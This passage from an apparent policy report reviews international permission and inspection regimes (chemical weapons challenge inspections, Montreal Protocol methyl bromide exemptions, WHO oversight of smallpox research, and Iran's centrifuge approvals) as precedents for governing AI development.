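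The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade body, could have been a powerful opponent of the inspection system, but it helped to design it and called its burdens "reasonable and acceptable", according to Smithson. The American military also had little left to defend, because US law already required the country to destroy its chemical arsenal whether or not it joined the treaty, and commanders believed that they could deter chemical attacks by other means. The great powers thus accepted their most intrusive inspections for a kind of weapon that at least one of them no longer wanted.

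### What the United States took back

The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it took effect, on the condition that no sample collected in the United States could leave the country for analysis. Congress put this condition into the implementing law of October 1998 and added a broader exception. Under Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the president may deny any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States".

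The law treats private owners differently. They may not legally obstruct an authorised inspection, but if they withhold consent to a challenge inspection, the government must first get a criminal search warrant. A judge would need evidence of probable cause, and a foreign government's suspicion might not be enough. Another part of the U.S. Code requires an FBI agent to accompany most inspection teams and bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from going along. The ban presumably reassured companies that a weapons inspection would not lead to fines for unrelated violations.

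The treaty permits the warrant requirement because it lets states respect their constitutional rules on searches. But it makes no exception for the president's power to refuse an inspection. Asada concludes that the United States would breach the treaty if it used that power, since a state cannot use its own law to excuse itself from an international duty.

Clinton administration officials defended the exception as standard wording that nobody would ever invoke. Senator Pete Domenici, a Republican, replied that if the United States did not intend to use it, including it "merely opens the door for other nations to follow our lead". The sample rule could do more harm in practice, because inspectors' portable instruments are restricted and full laboratory analysis may provide the best evidence of a violation. American laboratories could still analyse American samples, but other governments would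 have reason to doubt the results, just as the United States would doubt tests that a suspected country ran in its own laboratory.

Smithson reports that the chemical industry had not asked for these exceptions, and that two other countries soon told the OPCW's head, José Bustani, that they would copy the sample rule. Because nobody has requested a challenge inspection of an American site, no president has had to decide whether to refuse one. The power to refuse has therefore done the United States little harm so far, although it weakens any American complaint about another state's refusal.

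### Why governments have not used the right

According to Mathews, some people in 1992 expected at least three or four requests for challenge inspections a year in the treaty's early years. None had been made by the first review conference in 2003.

Deterrence may explain some of this. A government that knows inspectors could come at short notice may decide not to start a weapons programme, and there would be no evidence that deterrence had worked. Britain argued, though, that the threat would deter better if inspections happened reasonably often. India answered by comparing an inspection to entering another's house, which it said should not be casual or routine. Many developing countries treat a challenge inspection as a last resort after consultations. Asada thinks the treaty's text supports the view that a state can request one straight away.

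Deterrence cannot explain why governments that openly accuse others still do not ask for inspections, because these governments evidently do not think the suspects have been deterred. In 2003 the United States said it believed that Iran had stockpiled chemical weapons, and named Sudan as a concern. In 2026 the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* accused Russia of "habitual use of prohibited chemicals" and raised reports of chemical weapon use in Sudan.

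A failed inspection might leave the accuser worse off. If inspectors went to the wrong building or arrived too late, they could find nothing, and the public could take that as proof of innocence. The accuser would then find it harder to justify sanctions or other measures of its own. Asada thinks this worried the United States in particular. During the negotiations, it opposed giving the treaty's governing bodies the power to rule on whether a violation had occurred. A request for an inspection might also reveal what the accuser's spies and satellites could detect.

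States may also fear retaliation if they request an inspection. When the United States criticised Iran at the 2003 conference, Iran accused the United States of violating the treaty, partly through its implementing law. If the United States had formally requested an inspection, Iran might have demanded one of an American military site. Washington would then have had to admit the inspectors or break the treaty by keeping them out.

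Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) find in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states do not invoke challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. They conclude that inspections under an AI treaty should not depend on one state's willingness to accuse another, and suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger them automatically.

After a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites within a week. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. Russia, Syria's ally, would have needed 30 other votes in the Executive Council to block one. But if Syria had turned the inspectors away, the accusers would probably have had to seek punishment through the UN Security Council,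 where Russia had a veto. A request can therefore seem pointless when an ally can shield the accused state from punishment, even if the ally cannot stop the inspection.

Governments can also pursue concerns without a challenge inspection. The United States said in 2003 that it had used the treaty's consultation procedures many times, "often with great success". Inspectors can also visit by agreement. In January 2026 they went to a Syrian military base to examine undeclared items that might count as chemical weapons, after the Syrian authorities supplied the information needed for a safe visit (OPCW (2026)). This approach avoids a public accusation, but it works only if the government is willing to cooperate.

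Fear of failure and of a political quarrel probably explains better than deterrence why no state has requested a challenge inspection, since governments have made many accusations without following them up. The long disuse has also made the first request a more dramatic step. Asada suggests that a state start with a friendly request to inspect an ally over a technical question. Britain proposed a less accusatory kind of inspection in 1989, but developing countries did not want more inspections of their industry.

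### Permission to keep a former weapons plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives its members a power to refuse, though over a much smaller matter. Article V, in the OPCW's edition of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, requires states to destroy their chemical weapons factories. A state with a compelling need may ask to convert one to peaceful use instead, but must destroy it if the request is not approved. The Executive Council makes a recommendation, and the conference of all members decides and sets the conditions. If the members cannot reach consensus, approval needs two thirds of those voting, so abstentions do not count as refusals.

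A state that converts a weapons plant to civilian use must destroy the plant's specialised weapons equipment, then report on the site every year for ten years and keep it open to inspectors. A state already using a plant for civilian work when it joined could continue while it waited for a decision on its conversion request, provided it certified that it was not using the specialised equipment. When Libya joined in 2004, the deadline for conversion requests had passed, so members changed the rule to let it ask to make medicines at its former weapons plant at Rabta. States have converted roughly a quarter of the nearly 100 plants they declared.

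This is closer to an exemption than to prior approval of a strategic programme. The applicant has already promised to give up the weapons and wants to keep some useful buildings. If the members refuse, it loses an industrial asset, but its military position does not change. That makes a refusal much easier for a government to accept.

### The inspection protocol for biological weapons

The United States did not want a comparable inspection system for biological weapons. According to UNIDIR, American and British officials defended leaving inspectors out of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention by arguing that germ weapons had little military value. UNIDIR is somewhat sceptical of this explanation, because armed forces were also reluctant to give up chemical weapons, and the lack of agreed inspections gave governments a reason to put off banning those weapons.

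By 2001 negotiators had drafted a protocol to fill the gap. According to Asada, it provided for visits to declared sites, further visits to clear up questions, and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it that July, and the effort collapsed. Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to concerns about proprietary information. American officials also said the protocol would endanger biodefence secrets while doing little to catch cheats.

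Both complaints are harder to dismiss in biology. A company's most valuable secret may be the organism it grows, so a sample can reveal far more than a swab from a chemical plant. The same tanks can produce a vaccine one month and a weapon the next, and cleaning may remove much of the evidence. Managed access could have reduced the commercial risk, but it would probably have made the inspections less informative.

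Giving up a weapon was therefore not enough to make inspection acceptable. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. When it rejected the protocol more than 30 years later, it wanted to protect its companies' research and its own defensive work.

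## Exemptions under the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer by banning production of chemicals that destroy it. Once a ban takes effect, a country can make or import more of the chemical only under an exemption, which the members grant jointly. Governments have requested exemptions almost every year since the 1990s, whereas members of the Chemical Weapons Convention only occasionally have to decide whether a country may keep a former weapons plant.

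The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. In the 1970s scientists discovered that some manufactured chemicals were destroying it, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts these chemicals, was later extended to methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. Developed countries had to end their production and consumption of methyl bromide by 1 January 2005, except for what the treaty's members agreed to permit.

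The default favours the ban, because the limit stays at zero if the members reach no decision. In practice they decide by consensus, so one country can hold up another's exemption. But the treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, which lets countries use up stocks they made before the ban.

### Essential uses and critical uses

The treaty's members created essential-use exemptions in 1992 for CFCs and similar chemicals, and critical-use exemptions in 1997 for methyl bromide alone. *Decision IV/25* sets the criteria for essential uses, and *Decision IX/6* sets those for critical uses. Both were published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which hosts the treaty's secretariat.

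| | Essential use | Critical use |
|---|---|---|
| Test of need | Necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society | Going without would significantly disrupt a market |
| Who assesses the need | Outside experts advise and the members decide | The applicant's own government |
| Emergencies | Up to 20 tonnes if the secretariat approves | Up to 20 tonnes once the government has notified the secretariat |

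For both kinds of exemption, the applicant must also have no feasible and acceptable alternative, keep emissions low and be unable to meet the need from existing stocks. A developed country asking for methyl bromide must also have research under way on substitutes.

It is much easier to show that losing a chemical would disrupt a market than that it would endanger health or the functioning of society. Outside experts also don't review the claim of market disruption, since Decision IX/6 asks them to examine only the other criteria. The U.S. government's *2003 Nomination for a Critical Use Exemption for Methyl Bromide* emphasised this point, and recalled that many countries had wanted to phase out methyl bromide "and not agriculture". The members could still refuse a request, but without an independent finding on market disruption.

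UNEP's *Decision IX/7* lets a government use methyl bromide in an emergency and face a review afterwards. In December 2015 Israel reported using half a tonne on museum artefacts under this rule, according to the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP, 2016).

### How a request reaches the members

A company or farmers' association has to apply to its own government, because only governments can submit requests. TEAP's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2005) sets out the steps. The government reviews the application and, if it agrees, sends a nomination to the secretariat by 31 January. A technical committee questions the country's experts, and TEAP reports on whether the request meets the criteria. A working group of governments then considers the report, and the protocol's members decide at their annual meeting. If they agree, the government can license the applicant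 to obtain the chemical. Requests for methyl bromide go through much the same process.

National authorities reject many applications before international review. For 2016, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turned down tomato growers, almond growers and golf course superintendents, among others, because it found that they had workable alternatives.

The technical committee cannot check everything that governments tell it. Its co-chair told a meeting in 2004 that when the committee could not independently verify a claim, it gave the applicant the "benefit of the doubt", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–26 March 2004* (2004). Many delegates disliked this, and some thought the committee needed more money and staff to depend less on the applicants.

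### The American request for 2005

The largest request came from the United States. Randolph and Edwards (2006), two American appeals court judges, recounted the request's history in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The EPA invited applications in May 2002, and in February 2003 the government nominated 9,921 tonnes for 16 uses, including strawberries, tomatoes and turf. The treaty's members deadlocked over the exemptions in Nairobi that November. In March 2004 they had to hold an extraordinary meeting in Montreal, the first in the treaty's history, where they agreed to the following amounts.

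| | Tonnes | Share of US consumption in 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 9,921 | 39% |
| Total use allowed | 8,942 | 35% |
| Of which new production and imports | 7,659 | 30% |
| Of which existing stocks | 1,283 | 5% |

The members took about 13 months to decide on the nomination, and the whole process took about 22 months from the call for applications. The deadlock accounted for four of those months. None of this stopped production, because the decision came nine months before the ban. If the disagreement had lasted until January 2005, the default rule would have left the United States with no right to produce more.

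The total allowed was 979 tonnes, or about 10%, less than the request, and new production was 23% below the request. The members had accepted the technical committee's recommended total but limited new production to 30% of the 1991 level, with the rest coming from stocks. They also refused to grant exemptions for several years at once. An American draft, reproduced in UNEP's *Annex III*, would have set the amounts for 2005, 2006 and 2007 together. The European Community wanted yearly reviews and shrinking exemptions. It won the yearly reviews, so the United States had to seek approval each year.

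Although the members had agreed a cut in March, later that year they allowed industrialised countries, including the United States, more than 2,600 extra tonnes for 2005, according to Down To Earth (2004).

The members may also have misjudged how much new methyl bromide American farmers needed. In its nomination, the United States said that existing stocks would probably run out during 2003 and 2004. Judges Randolph and Edwards found that the record instead suggested a stockpile at least as large as the country's entire 2005 exemption. The EPA would not publish the total while companies were fighting its disclosure in court. If the judges were right, farmers might have got through 2005 without any new production.

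The United States also had more bargaining power than most applicants. Before the Montreal meeting, there were rumours that it might leave the treaty over methyl bromide, although senior American officials then restated their commitment to the treaty. Other members could have blocked the exemption, but they had to consider whether a treaty without the United States would protect the ozone layer better than one with a generous exemption for American farms.

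### How the American requests ended

American requests for methyl bromide shrank as farmers found other ways to kill pests. The request for 2009 was 19.5% of the 1991 level, according to the EPA's *2009 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*. For 2016 the members allowed 235 tonnes, less than 1% of the 1991 level, and the EPA licensed only 141 tonnes after deducting leftover material and some of the stocks. The 2016 rule, published in the Federal Register (2015), covered strawberry fields and dry-cured ham. For 2017 the United States requested about three tonnes for ham, then withdrew the request. UNEP's *Decision XXVII/3* lists no American use for that year.

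The exemptions thus lasted 12 years beyond the ban. *A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, credits the Obama administration with reducing them faster. The annual reviews probably helped, since officials had to explain why American growers still needed a chemical that growers elsewhere were abandoning. But Washington was also spending heavily on substitutes. The Agriculture Department's main research service had spent $135.5 million on them by 2002, before the protocol's members had considered any American request.

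Smaller applicants have been treated more strictly. Canada wanted about five tonnes of methyl bromide for strawberry plants in 2017 because it feared that a substitute, chloropicrin, would contaminate drinking water. The technical committee pointed out that the mixture Canada already used was 40% chloropicrin and had not contaminated the water. According to Tateya's *Methyl Bromide Overseas Circumstances*, the committee declined to recommend the exemption, and Canada dropped the request. The committee also cut a South African request for mills and houses from 83 tonnes to 59. Neither case shows whether the members would have been as strict with a large applicant.

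The treaty still leaves methyl bromide for quarantine, such as fumigating wooden pallets before export, outside the ban. Governments need no exemption for that.

### NRDC v. EPA

NRDC sued the EPA over the rule that put the 2005 exemption into effect. The rule stayed within the members' limits on total use and new production, so the dispute was about the conditions attached to those limits. NRDC argued that the EPA should have reduced new production to reflect the size of the stockpile, reserved the stockpile for critical uses, and checked again whether farmers could manage with less. Its expert estimated that the new production would cause more than 10 deaths and 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer.

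The Clean Air Act allows the EPA to exempt methyl bromide only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol". NRDC argued that the members' decisions therefore bind the agency, but in August 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the decisions are not "law" within the meaning of the Act and that American courts cannot enforce them. The court called the treaty's provision for exemptions an "agreement to agree", because it leaves the members to settle exemptions later and specifies no conditions.

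Judge Randolph, writing for the court, warned that treating the decisions as law would raise constitutional problems. Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or let that body amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. Randolph imagined a treaty to save fossil fuel whose members later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, and he thought nobody would say that this had changed American law. The court interpreted the treaty and the Act so that it did not have to decide whether such a delegation would be unconstitutional. Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the court had not decided whether the United States must obey an international tribunal whose judgments it has promised to accept.

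In *NRDC v. EPA*, published on Opinio Juris, Duncan Hollis, a lawyer on the American delegation when the members made the decision, criticised the court's ruling. The court had treated the decisions as either enforceable in American courts or merely political, but Hollis pointed out that they could bind the United States under international law without giving anyone the right to sue there. The court had also inferred that the other members saw the decisions as political because none had started a complaint against Washington. Hollis replied that they might have thought the EPA was complying.

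Cotter (2008), in *Unconstitutionally Limiting Congressional Treaty Power*, makes a good objection to the speed limit comparison. The imaginary treaty didn't mention speed limits, whereas the real one bans methyl bromide and expressly lets the members decide on exceptions. Cotter's claim that the EPA permitted more than the members had agreed is less convincing, because the EPA's rule kept to both of their totals.

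Hollis feared that the EPA could now ignore the members' limits without legal consequences, but the ruling may not go that far. The zero limit is in the treaty itself, and Congress incorporated the treaty into American law and provided that the stricter rule governs where the treaty and American law conflict (quoted in EPA 2002). If the members had allowed no methyl bromide at all, NRDC could have sued to enforce the ban without relying on any later decision by the members. The ruling therefore probably weakens conditions attached to a permission more than it weakens an outright refusal. It would still make enforcement harder for any AI approval body whose individual decisions Congress had not made binding.

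The EPA kept following the members' decisions after the ruling. Its rule for 2016 described this as "honoring commitments" the United States had made under the treaty, and allowed less new production than the members did. The EPA's *Methyl Bromide* page still tells applicants that the members must authorise their use of the chemical. The members' veto over American production now depended more on the US government's wish to stay in good standing than on American courts.

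### Why governments agreed to ask

Substitutes probably mattered most. The companies that made CFCs could expect to sell the replacements, and a ban would spare them competition from cheaper CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986. Farmers had less to gain, and they needed different substitutes for different crops, soils and climates. Earth Negotiations Bulletin contrasts the chemical industry's cooperation with resistance from agriculture, where users were more scattered and often more vocal.

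The treaty gave American farmers more time to use methyl bromide. US law had set 2001 as the end date, but in 1998 Congress postponed it to 2005 and authorised exemptions, to match the international schedule. For these farmers, asking foreign governments for permission was better than the domestic ban they would otherwise have faced.

The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in the banned chemicals with non-members, so a country that refused to join could lose both suppliers and customers. According to the Global Atmosphere Division's summary of the 1992 decisions, non-members could avoid these restrictions by proving that they complied fully with the treaty's controls. They would still have no vote.

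Developing countries received extra years before the bans applied to them, and in 1990 the members set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the additional costs of switching to other chemicals. China and India joined the protocol only after the members had agreed to create the fund, which had spent more than $1.3 billion by 2004. Some developing countries that gave up methyl bromide early complained later that their farmers had to compete with American and European farmers who were still using it under exemptions.

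The harm from CFCs was also easier to see than the harms most arms control tries to prevent. In 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica, and thinner ozone threatened people in every country. A government that gave up CFCs protected its own citizens as well as everyone else's. The exemptions made the ban easier to accept, because a government could agree to it without being sure every industry would find a substitute in time.

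### Rockets, solvents and fire extinguishers

Some essential-use exemptions were closer to strategic work because they covered rockets. In 1995 the members authorised methyl chloroform, a solvent, for making rocket motors for the American Space Shuttle and the Titan, which launched military satellites. According to UNEP, outside experts were to review the amounts every year and check every two years whether the use was still essential. In 1998 the members let the United States keep using what remained of a 176-tonne allowance until it ran out or safe alternatives were in place (UNEP). By 2003 the two programmes needed only 13 tonnes a year, according to the EPA.

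Russia asked for CFC-113, another solvent, for its aerospace industry. It submitted its request for 2007 several weeks late, which left the experts too little time for a full review. In UNEP's *Decision XVIII/8*, the members allowed 150 tonnes, slightly less than the 160 tonnes Russia had used in 2006, but for one year only. They also asked Russia to explain in detail why existing alternatives would not work. Russia later gave the technical committee the information it wanted about present and future use, as UNEP's *Decision XXIII/3* records. By 2015 the allowance had fallen to 75 tonnes, and in UNEP's *Decision XXVI/3* the members encouraged Russia to finish the phase-out by 2016.

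Both powers therefore accepted that foreign governments could refuse them a material used in important rocket programmes, and Russia answered outsiders' questions about its aerospace industry. This is more than either accepted for its nuclear tests. But the members were deciding only about cleaning solvents, and had no say over what the rockets carried or whether they flew. Engineers could eventually replace the solvents without giving up any rockets.

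Armed forces could often avoid requesting an exemption. They used halons, which also destroy ozone, to put out fires in tanks and aircraft. The treaty does not restrict the use of existing stocks, so the US Defense Department could build up a reserve of halons and keep using them after production stopped.

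## World Health Organization approval of smallpox research in the United States and Russia

The United States and Russia hold the only authorised stocks of live smallpox virus, and their scientists are supposed to get permission from the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, before starting each project that uses the virus. WHO's approval applies to individual research projects, whereas members of the Montreal Protocol decide how much of a banned chemical a country may use. Few other arrangements give an international body prior approval over research inside two rival powers. The United States left WHO in January 2026, so the arrangement now depends partly on a government that is no longer a member.

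### Why two laboratories still have the virus

Smallpox killed about 2 million people in 1967, the year WHO renewed its vaccination campaign. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and in 1980 an expert commission declared the disease eradicated. According to *Research with variola virus after smallpox eradication* (Moss and Smith, 2021), the commission recommended that only laboratories working with WHO keep the smallpox virus (variola), and that inspectors visit them periodically. All other laboratories had to destroy their stocks or hand them over. The two approved laboratories were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at a Moscow institute, whose role later passed to VECTOR, a state laboratory in Koltsovo, Siberia. In 2021 Atlanta held 360 different samples of the virus and VECTOR held 120, according to WHO (2022).

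In 1996 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, set June 1999 as the date for destroying these stocks. In 1999 the Assembly postponed their destruction so that scientists could finish developing tests, drugs and safer vaccines, and WHO set up the Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research to oversee the work. In 2002 the Assembly postponed destruction again without setting a new date. In 2007 it ordered inspections every two years and a major review of the research.

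One review commissioned by WHO concluded in 2010 that the smallpox virus stocks served no essential public health purpose, according to Asher's *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (2026). The World Health Assembly still let the United States and Russia keep them. It endorsed keeping the stocks again in 2024 and plans another review in 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

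The Assembly has never revoked its 1996 decision that the virus should be destroyed, so the two laboratories in effect hold it under an exemption. This helps explain why their governments accepted outside approval of experiments. If they had refused oversight, they would have had a much weaker case for keeping a virus that other members had agreed to destroy. But delay favours keeping the stocks, because they remain until the laboratories in Atlanta and Koltsovo destroy them.

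### From proposal to permission

A laboratory that wants to use live smallpox virus submits a proposal to WHO. According to *Report on work with live variola virus*, a presentation by Hutson, the head of the CDC's poxvirus branch, American applicants are expected to show compelling earlier results with a related virus and a reason why they now need smallpox virus itself, such as a request for data from the US drug regulator.

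The full committee or a technical subcommittee with poxvirus experts then debates the proposal. The committee makes a recommendation, and WHO's staff give the formal approval. Moss and Smith say the result is either a refusal or permission for a defined period and purpose. Geoffrey Smith sat on the committee and had once chaired it. The committee reports every year to WHO's director-general and executive board, and its reports also go to the Assembly. The Assembly decides whether to keep the virus and what the research is for, but normally leaves individual projects to the committee and staff.

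WHO's description of the committee as advisory is therefore a little misleading. According to Talk With Rattan's *Trump’s W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025), WHO can grant or refuse permission. The default also favours refusal, since a project is not supposed to start without WHO's approval.

The director-general appoints the committee's members, who serve as individual experts. The 15 members in 2021 included the head of VECTOR and a senior CDC official, both as permanent representatives of their laboratories, and the director of an American biodefence centre. The applicants have seats on the committee that judges their proposals, which is a weakness, but this also lets each laboratory question its rival's plans. WHO's forms record votes for and against each proposal and a majority opinion, so a single member apparently cannot veto a proposal.

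An American study of mice shows how detailed this control can be. Smallpox naturally infects only people, which makes it hard to test drugs, so CDC scientists gave mice parts of a human immune system. They infected the mice and treated some with the drug tecovirimat for 14 days. All the untreated mice died. The drug was fully effective only when treatment began on the day of infection. When treatment began later, half the mice died.

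The scientists wanted to try again with either a different strain of mouse or 21 days of treatment, which required an amendment to their existing permission. They raised the idea at the committee's meeting in early November 2021. The members who reviewed the written request supported it by seven votes to none, and WHO approved it that December. The wait was much shorter than the 13 months the United States spent on its first methyl bromide request.

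### How many projects WHO has refused

WHO's published decisions contain many approvals, some changes and very few signs of refusal.

| Period | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | All the live-virus proposals that the subcommittee approved were extensions of existing work |
| 2018 | WHO approved 10 continuing projects |
| 2019–2020 | WHO partly approved the mouse study, then approved it further a year later |
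| 2021 | The committee backed continuing 12 projects, five Russian and seven American, and WHO approved the mouse amendment |
| 2023 | The CDC had eight approved projects, including a new one on an mRNA vaccine |

The figures for 2018 come from WHO's report to the 2019 Assembly, in which WHO said the committee had assessed all ten projects. A high approval rate does not by itself show that the committee approves proposals without scrutiny, because only two laboratories can apply, their representatives attend the meetings, and they have little reason to submit proposals they expect the committee to reject.

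The committee seems to find it hard to end work it has already allowed. By 2021 it had twice formally advised that scientists no longer needed live virus to develop tests or vaccines. Yet six of the 12 projects it agreed to continue that year were for tests or vaccines. The laboratories answered that they used the smallpox virus itself only in the last stage, after working with related viruses. Years earlier, the People's Health Movement's *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, delivered on behalf of several campaign groups, had argued that the number of projects should have been falling towards zero by 2011 but was rising instead.

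The laboratories have some evidence that substitutes for live virus can mislead. Hutson describes an automated smallpox test that detected the virus's DNA but missed the whole virus because the equipment failed to extract the DNA. Adding a buffer solution solved the problem, but scientists who had tested only DNA would not have noticed it. This supports keeping a final check with live virus, which is a much narrower use than open-ended research.

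### The dispute over genetic engineering

In November 2004 the committee recommended letting scientists genetically engineer the smallpox virus for the first time. They would insert a gene that makes infected cells glow green, so that machines could quickly detect whether a drug was working. Smith, then the committee's chair, said this could make screening 10 or 100 times faster (Walgate 2004, *Gene manipulation for variola?*). It would also reduce the time staff spent handling live virus.

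The committee's conditions were that only the two authorised laboratories do the work, that their own institutional and national safety committees review it, and that the scientific subcommittee see a detailed proposal. WHO also reported that the committee wanted a full safety assessment. Similar changes to related viruses had not made them more dangerous, but nobody had engineered smallpox before, and Smith acknowledged that the result was uncertain.

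Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox* reports at least six more recommendations from the same meeting. One would have let laboratories around the world work with pieces of smallpox DNA containing up to 20% of the virus's genome. This was arguably a bigger change than the green marker, because it would have spread smallpox DNA well beyond Atlanta and Koltsovo.

This was not yet a decision, and a WHO spokesman told Walgate that the plan would go to the director-general and executive board before the Assembly considered it in May 2005. There, governments reacted with "grave concern" to what they saw as American plans to engineer the virus, according to Global Health Watch's *4.09 Smallpox eradication*, a briefing from campaigners who favour destruction. In 2004 neither Smith nor WHO would say which laboratory had made the proposal. That secrecy probably added to the concern, since governments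 had to judge a plan without knowing whose it was.

WHO did forbid a similar kind of experiment, in which scientists put a smallpox gene into a related poxvirus. In a presentation from about the end of 2023, Hutson marks this as "not permitted by WHO" and warns that it could inadvertently make the related virus more harmful. The short list of refusals understates the prohibition's effect, because a laboratory that knows a whole class of work is forbidden will not apply to do it. As for the green marker, none of the projects on WHO's 2021 list involves altering the smallpox virus's genes.

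The dispute also changed who made the decision in practice. WHO's staff have the final say on a routine extension, but a new kind of experiment drew in governments that had no smallpox virus or laboratory of their own. Those governments bore some of the risk of an escape and gained little from faster drug screening in Atlanta, so they had good reason to be more cautious than the scientists on the committee.

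### What the inspectors check

The 2007 resolution requires WHO to inspect both laboratories every two years. Independent experts carry out the inspections, and WHO publishes their reports after removing sensitive scientific and security details. According to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, the visits usually take place when a laboratory has shut down for its annual maintenance and staff have decontaminated it. Inspectors can then enter areas that are hard to reach when scientists are handling live virus.

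WHO's inspectors examine the building, security, emergency plans and staff training. They also read documents, talk to employees and grade each problem they find by urgency. In 2017 the team found nothing new in Atlanta that needed immediate correction, but it wanted further work on some points. Past teams have made scores of recommendations there, including some about checking staff pressure suits.

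These inspections are routine and publicly known long in advance. In February 2025, a WHO spokesman said the next one would be in May 2026. The inspections are mainly meant to prevent the virus from escaping by accident. Inspectors do not search the country for other stocks, and a team that arrives after decontamination will not see the experiments.

WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists eight visits to Atlanta and seven to Koltsovo since 2009. The timetable has often slipped. The longest gap between visits was in Russia, from February 2019 to October 2023. After pandemic delays, WHO planned a visit for December 2021, then moved it to 2022 because of the inspectors' availability, but it did not take place until 2023.

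Research continued in the meantime. VECTOR used live virus in one study in 2021, and that November the committee supported continuing all five of VECTOR's projects, although inspectors had not visited the laboratory for almost three years. An overdue inspection evidently does not suspend permission to do research. If it did, both laboratories would have had a strong reason to get inspectors in on time.

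### The American exit from WHO

President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO on 20 January 2025, and a week later the CDC received instructions to end all collaboration with WHO. It was unclear whether this included smallpox. Talk With Rattan found that the CDC and WHO gave apparently contradictory answers. Thomas Frieden, a former head of the CDC, warned that the United States needed to belong to WHO to inspect the Russian laboratory.

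Russia admitted a WHO team from 3 to 8 November 2025, while the American withdrawal was still pending. The United States formally left on 22 January 2026. After that, it would deal with WHO only to complete the withdrawal, according to the CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026).

In a letter of 12 March, 20 senators asked the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, whether the United States still recognised WHO's role in inspecting U.S. smallpox stocks (U.S. Senate, 2026). They also asked whether CDC staff, who had taken part in inspections of the Russian stocks, could still do so. The senators warned that Russia might stop complying if the United States did.

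WHO's inspectors nevertheless visited Atlanta from 27 April to 1 May 2026, slightly ahead of schedule and three months after the exit. WHO (2026) reported that they found no problem requiring immediate correction and asked for a follow-up action plan. The American government had some reason to admit inspectors from an organisation it had just denounced and left. Turning them away would have given Russia an excuse to do the same and made other countries wonder what the CDC was hiding.

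It is much less clear whether American scientists still ask WHO for permission. The newest committee report on WHO's website covers a meeting in November 2024, before Trump's order. The CDC's statement does not appear to allow sending research proposals to WHO, but it did not appear to allow the Atlanta inspection either. Permissions last for a defined period, so those granted before the exit will expire unless they are renewed.

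Letting inspectors in once every two years is also easier than letting a foreign committee refuse an experiment. The 2026 visit is therefore weak evidence that Washington would obey a refusal. WHO's right to inspect has so far survived the US withdrawal, but it is not publicly known whether its power to refuse experiments has.

### Weak law, hidden stocks and low stakes

WHO's authority over smallpox research comes from World Health Assembly resolutions. No treaty requires the United States or Russia to submit experiments for approval, and WHO cannot punish a laboratory that goes ahead without permission. The US exit from WHO therefore changed less in law than it may seem, because the arrangement already depended on both governments' willingness to take part. The arrangement could also end more quietly than a treaty would, because a laboratory could stop sending in proposals.

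The system also covers only the virus that governments admit to having. American intelligence has assessed that Russia probably hides some smallpox for military use, according to Talk With Rattan. The Soviet Union never supplied evidence that it had destroyed all its weaponised smallpox, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Box the Pox* (2024). Michael Osterholm, a disease expert at the University of Minnesota, said North Korea might have some too (CIDRAP News, *National Academies report says US not ready for intentional, accidental smallpox outbreak*). Governments can also overlook stocks. In 2014 workers at a laboratory in Maryland found six forgotten vials from the 1950s.

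Laboratories may be able to make future smallpox stocks without the existing samples. Moss and Smith think the ability to build poxviruses from synthetic DNA may undermine any decision to destroy those samples. In February 2020 a Swiss laboratory rebuilt the virus that causes Covid-19 about a week after receiving DNA fragments. The smallpox genome is several times longer and so harder to build, but the obstacles are technical skill and access to DNA, which WHO's committee does not control.

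The approved research matters only modestly to either government. It aims to develop tests, vaccines and drugs, and the 2007 resolution requires that any resulting products be available to WHO's members, as the *Summary report of the 24th and 25th meetings* (2024) notes. Some of these products have commercial value. Russia licensed a smallpox drug and a vaccine in late 2022 (Lewis, *Committee on the current state of Research, Development, and Stockpiling*, 2023), and American companies sell others. But scientists can do most of the development with related viruses, so a refusal by WHO would usually delay a company or laboratory somewhat and deprive it of a useful final test.

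Neither country would lose a weapon if WHO refused a research proposal. A government that wanted to make a weapon from smallpox would be very unlikely to describe the work to a committee that includes the head of its rival's laboratory. The United States was much less willing to open its wider biodefence work to outsiders. It rejected the inspection protocol for biological weapons in 2001, two years after WHO's committee began overseeing its smallpox research.

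## The approval of Iran's nuclear research under the 2015 deal

In 2015 Iran gave foreign governments a say over its next generation of centrifuges, which mattered far more to it than smallpox research does to the United States or Russia. Centrifuges are fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and more powerful ones let a state produce bomb material sooner or in a smaller, better hidden plant. Of the seven cases, this is the closest precedent for outside approval of successor training, because Iran needed permission to turn a new design into a working machine.

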